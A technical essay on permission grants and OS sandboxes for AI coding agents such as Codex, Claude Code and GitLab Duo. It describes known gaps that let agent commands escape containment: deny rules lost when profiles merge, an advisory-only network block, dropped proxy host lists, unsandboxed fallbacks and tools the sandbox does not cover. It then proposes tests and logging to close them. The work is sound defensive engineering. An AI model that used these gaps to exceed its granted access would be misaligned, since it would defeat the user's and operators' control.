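**macOS** has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. Codex generates a policy file for it, so adding a folder for one command only means generating a different file.

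**Linux and WSL** use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the disk. Codex makes the whole disk read-only, adds the writable folders, and then makes the protected folders inside them read-only again. If it added the writable folders last, the protected folders could become writable. A kernel filter called seccomp restricts network access. Bubblewrap works best with user namespaces, a kernel feature that some containers don't allow. In those containers, Codex can fall back on Landlock, an older mechanism, but only for simpler rules.

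Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how OpenAI built one. Codex creates two extra Windows users and runs commands as one of them. Windows lets a command write to a file only if both that user and an identity on the command's restricted list, such as one Codex created for the sandbox, have permission. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` but not from `CodexSandboxOnline`. Granting network access presumably changes which of the two users runs the next command.

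Setting this up requires administrator rights. An earlier prototype didn't need them and tried to block the network by setting environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. A program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls the block "only advisory". OpenAI still offers an `unelevated` mode as a fallback and describes its network isolation as weaker. In that mode, some traffic may therefore still get through after the user refuses network access.

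Windows also stores file permissions on the folders themselves. Codex adds an entry for its sandbox identity to each writable folder's access list, and ending a grant in Codex's memory would not remove that entry. Wiesen describes the entries for the working directory and for folders named in the settings, but not for temporary grants. Expired grants are therefore worth testing with particular care on Windows.

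### Why Codex refuses some commands

A platform can't always enforce a given combination of rules. For example, the unelevated Windows sandbox may be unable to block reads of one folder inside a larger readable area. OpenAI says that on all three systems, Codex refuses to run the command in such cases, rather than ignoring the rule it can't enforce or running the command without a sandbox.

Refusing is the only one of these choices that keeps the command within what the user approved. However, the user may approve a request and then see the command fail. A harness can avoid some of these failures by checking, before showing the prompt, whether it can enforce the request. When it refuses, the error message should include the rule that caused the problem.

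The sandbox also covers only some of the agent's tools. In Codex it applies to local commands, while app connectors, outside tool servers and browser tools have their own controls. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a similar division in Claude Code. A `denyRead` rule in the sandbox settings stops shell commands from reading a file, but it does not stop Claude Code's built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. On native Windows, Claude Code runs shell commands without a sandbox. A test of a denied file should therefore try to read it with every tool the agent has.

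### Deny rules lost in the merge

In early March 2026, Codex was moving from an older, simpler sandbox format to one that could describe exceptions. When a command came with additional permissions, some of the code still rebuilt the file rules through the older format. According to the description of pull request 13451, which fixed the problem, this conversion could erase deny rules. The description is preserved in the history of *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex.

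If a profile allows writing everywhere except `/srv/keys` and the model asks for write access to `/srv/out`, the request should change nothing, because the profile already allows it. But the faulty merge removed the deny rule, so the profile appeared to allow writing to the whole disk. Codex used a similar check to decide whether a command needed the operating system's sandbox, and could therefore skip the sandbox.

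When this happens, the command runs normally, and a write to `/srv/keys` succeeds when it should have failed. Ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the defect, because few people try to write to a folder they have deliberately closed.

The fix, dated 8 March, keeps deny rules when Codex adds read or write access. Codex also now checks for exceptions, as well as write access to the root directory, before skipping the sandbox. A regression test confirms that a profile with write access everywhere except in certain folders still needs the sandbox.

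### Defects in replacing a profile

When reviewing pull request 18279, which lets a client replace the whole permission profile, viyatb-oai raised the two problems mentioned in the section on lifetimes. Both can leave an agent with broader access than the user intended, even if every grant is correct.

**A rejected profile.** Suppose a session can write to all of `~/work`, and the developer tries to limit the next turn to `~/work/api`. The new profile also contains a rule that the platform can't enforce. In the draft that viyatb-oai reviewed, the following happened:

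1. The client sent the profile and the developer's message together.
2. The app-server put the profile change in a queue, put the message behind it, and told the client that the turn had started.
3. Codex took the profile from the queue, found the problem and sent an error event.
4. Codex then took the message from the queue and ran it with write access to all of `~/work`.

The client therefore received a successful reply and, separately, an error. If it displayed only the reply, the developer could not tell that the old permissions still applied. A scripted client can test for this by sending an invalid profile with a message that triggers a write to `~/work/other`. The request should fail, and no command should run.

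bolinfest merged the pull request on 22 April 2026. Its final description doesn't mention this problem, so a fix remains unconfirmed.

In the draft, a profile sent by a client could turn the network on or off but did not carry the proxy's settings, so Codex used defaults instead. This dropped the list of allowed hosts and the rules for blocked hosts, local addresses and sockets. Selecting a profile by name kept these settings, so the same permissions could behave differently depending on how the client specified them.

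This defect could affect users who had changed nothing, because the next pull request in the series made clients send back the profile they already had. Restarting a conversation could therefore be enough to trigger it. A connection to an unlisted host would then succeed, and the proxy might not log it. viyatb-oai gave this problem a higher priority than the rejected profile.

GitHub marks the comment about the proxy as outdated, which means the code beneath it changed, but the new code may not keep the host list. A simple check is to allow one host, resume the conversation with the profile Codex returned, and try to reach a second host.

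The evidence is better for another problem in the same pull request. Codex's automatic reviewer found that a client could send both the old and new kinds of sandbox setting when resuming a conversation already in memory. According to the pull request's final description, Codex now rejects this combination.

### A GitLab flow that ran without its sandbox

GitLab's Duo agents run jobs, called flows, on servers, in a sandbox provided by Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT). According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if SRT is missing or the job lacks the privileges to use it, the default is to run the flow with no sandbox and write a warning to the job log. GitLab's network settings then no longer apply, so the flow can reach any destination that the server can.

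GitLab chose this default so that flows would keep working. But people have little reason to read the log of a successful job, so a team could spend weeks refining its list of allowed hosts without noticing that the list has no effect.

GitLab 19.6 added a stricter setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail if there is no sandbox. A top-level group owner can apply the setting to every project in the group, and an administrator can apply it to an entire self-hosted GitLab installation. Individual projects can't turn it off.

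The setting looks for a command named `srt`. Projects with their own container image or setup script control which program has that name, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation for them. GitLab suggests restricting outgoing traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the server.

Testing what the sandbox does is safer than checking that it is installed. Before the agent starts, the job could try to write to a forbidden folder and connect to a forbidden host from inside the sandbox, and stop if either attempt succeeds. The company should keep this check somewhere the project can't edit.

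### Tests for the whole path

Codex's tests mostly check individual parts of its code, such as whether a merged list still contains a deny rule. A designer also needs tests that run a real command and check the result. These tests should use the real harness and operating system, but they work better with scripts in place of the model and the client. The scripts send fixed requests and answers, whereas a live model may word a request differently each time or never attempt the write being tested.

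The tests below use a project in `/home/test/app` under the `:workspace` profile. Unless the table gives another request, the scripted model sends this one:

```text
write     /home/test/data
deny      /home/test/data/secrets
network   on
```

All paths in the table are inside `/home/test`. "Connect" means reaching a server the tester controls on another machine, because Codex treats local addresses differently.

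| Case | Answer | Must work | Must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No permissions | Write `app/a` | Write `data/a`, connect |
| Equal | The whole request | Write `data/a`, connect | Write `data/secrets/a` |
| Narrower | Write `data/out` | Write `data/out/a` | Write `data/a`, connect |
| Network only | Network | Connect, read `data/secrets/key` | Write `data/a` |
| Wider | Write `/home/test`, network | Connect | Write `notes/a`, write `data/secrets/a` |
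| Similar name | Write `data` and `database` | Write `data/a` | Write `database/a`, connect |
| Extra carve-out | The request, plus deny `data/logs` | Write `data/a`, connect | Write `data/logs/a`, write `data/secrets/a` |
| Changed directory | Write `:cwd` for the session, as requested, then a new turn in `other` | Write `app/a` | Write `other/a` |
| Expired turn | The whole request for one turn, then a new turn | Write `app/a` | Write `data/a`, connect |
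| Absent approver | None, with the policy set to `never` | Write `app/a` | Write `data/a`, connect |

The "must work" column matters as much as the last one, because a harness that blocked everything would pass every test of what must fail. After each attempted write, the test should look for the file from outside the sandbox instead of relying on the command's error message.

The table leaves out `data/a` for the wider answer because a product may drop the oversized file rule or trim it. The test should record which the product does and fail if a later version changes that behavior unexpectedly.

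The changed-directory test has to start under `:read-only`. Under `:workspace`, the baseline would make `other` writable as soon as the working directory changed, and access that came from the profile would be mistaken for a fault in the grant. The read in the network-only test detects a deny rule left behind after a refusal. Its expected result is correct only if a carve-out in a request limits that request alone, so a designer who chose the other meaning would need to change it.

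### Properties to test on random profiles

A fixed table covers only the mistakes its author thought of. A property test generates many random requests, answers and baselines, and checks rules that should hold for all of them. R(x), A(x) and G(x) are again the access levels that the request, the answer and the grant give a path x. B(x) is the baseline level, C(x) is the ceiling, and E(x) is the level that a command ends up with:

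```text
G(x) ≤ R(x)                  the grant never exceeds the request
G(x) ≤ A(x)                  the grant never exceeds the answer
E(x) ≤ max(B(x), G(x))       merging adds nothing of its own
E(x) ≤ C(x)                  the ceiling holds after the merge
```

The same rules apply to network access, where "off" ranks below "on". The third line would have caught the lost deny rules in pull request 13451, where the merged profile allowed access to `/srv/keys` even though neither the baseline nor the grant did.

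These inequalities aren't sufficient, because a harness that granted nothing would satisfy the first three. More properties are needed:

- If the answer equals the request, the grant gives the same access as the request.
- An empty answer leaves the agent's access exactly as it was.
- Removing a permission from the answer, or adding a deny rule to it, never increases the grant.
- A deny rule in the baseline survives the merge unless the grant names a path inside the denied area.
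- Saving a grant, loading it again or converting it between message formats doesn't change the access it gives.
- A stored grant gives the same access after the working directory changes.

Completely random paths seldom overlap, so most tests that use them would prove little. Building every path from a few short names, such as `a`, `b` and `ab`, works better. Including both `a` and `ab` exposes code that confuses a folder with another whose name begins the same way. With three names and at most three levels of folders, only 39 paths are possible below the starting folder, so the test can check all of them for each random case. Patterns also need some file names to match, such as `.env` at each level.

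The test should determine the expected access with its own simple code. If it calls the function that the harness uses, it will repeat that function's mistakes. For example, if a lookup ignores deny patterns, a test built on the same lookup will pass even when a denied file is writable.

Starting a sandbox for every random case would be slow, so a team can check most cases in memory and run a small sample as real commands on each operating system. When a random case fails, the team should add it to the fixed tests so that the defect can't return unnoticed.

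### What to log

Tests before release can't reproduce every user's machine, so a product also needs records of what happens in use. OpenAI lets companies export Codex events, including approval decisions, tool results, and connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked. When security software on its own computers flags a suspicious event, OpenAI's security staff use these logs to help find out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

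For permission requests, the log should contain:

- **The request.** Record the full paths, the original relative entries, the working directory and the model's reason.
- **The answer.** Record it exactly as it arrived, with its lifetime and whether it came from a user, a reviewer, a hook or a time limit.
- **The grant.** Record what remained and what the cap removed. If one client often sends extra permissions, it probably has a bug.
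- **Each command's sandbox.** Record the combined rules, the grants they included and the mechanism that enforced them. If there was no sandbox, a separate field should record that, so that an administrator can set an alert for it.
- **Blocked access.** Record the path or host and the rule that blocked it, where the operating system reports them.
- **The end of the grant.** Record when it ended and why, and list any programs still running with the old access.

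All the log entries for one request should share an ID so that a program can compare each grant with its request and answer, using the same inequalities as the tests. The program can't make this comparison if the log contains only "approved".

The agent must not be able to edit these records, so the log belongs outside every folder its commands can write to. The records may also contain sensitive data, such as customers' names in paths or passwords in commands. OpenAI's example configuration also exports the text of users' prompts. A company that needs only the permission history can leave that option off.
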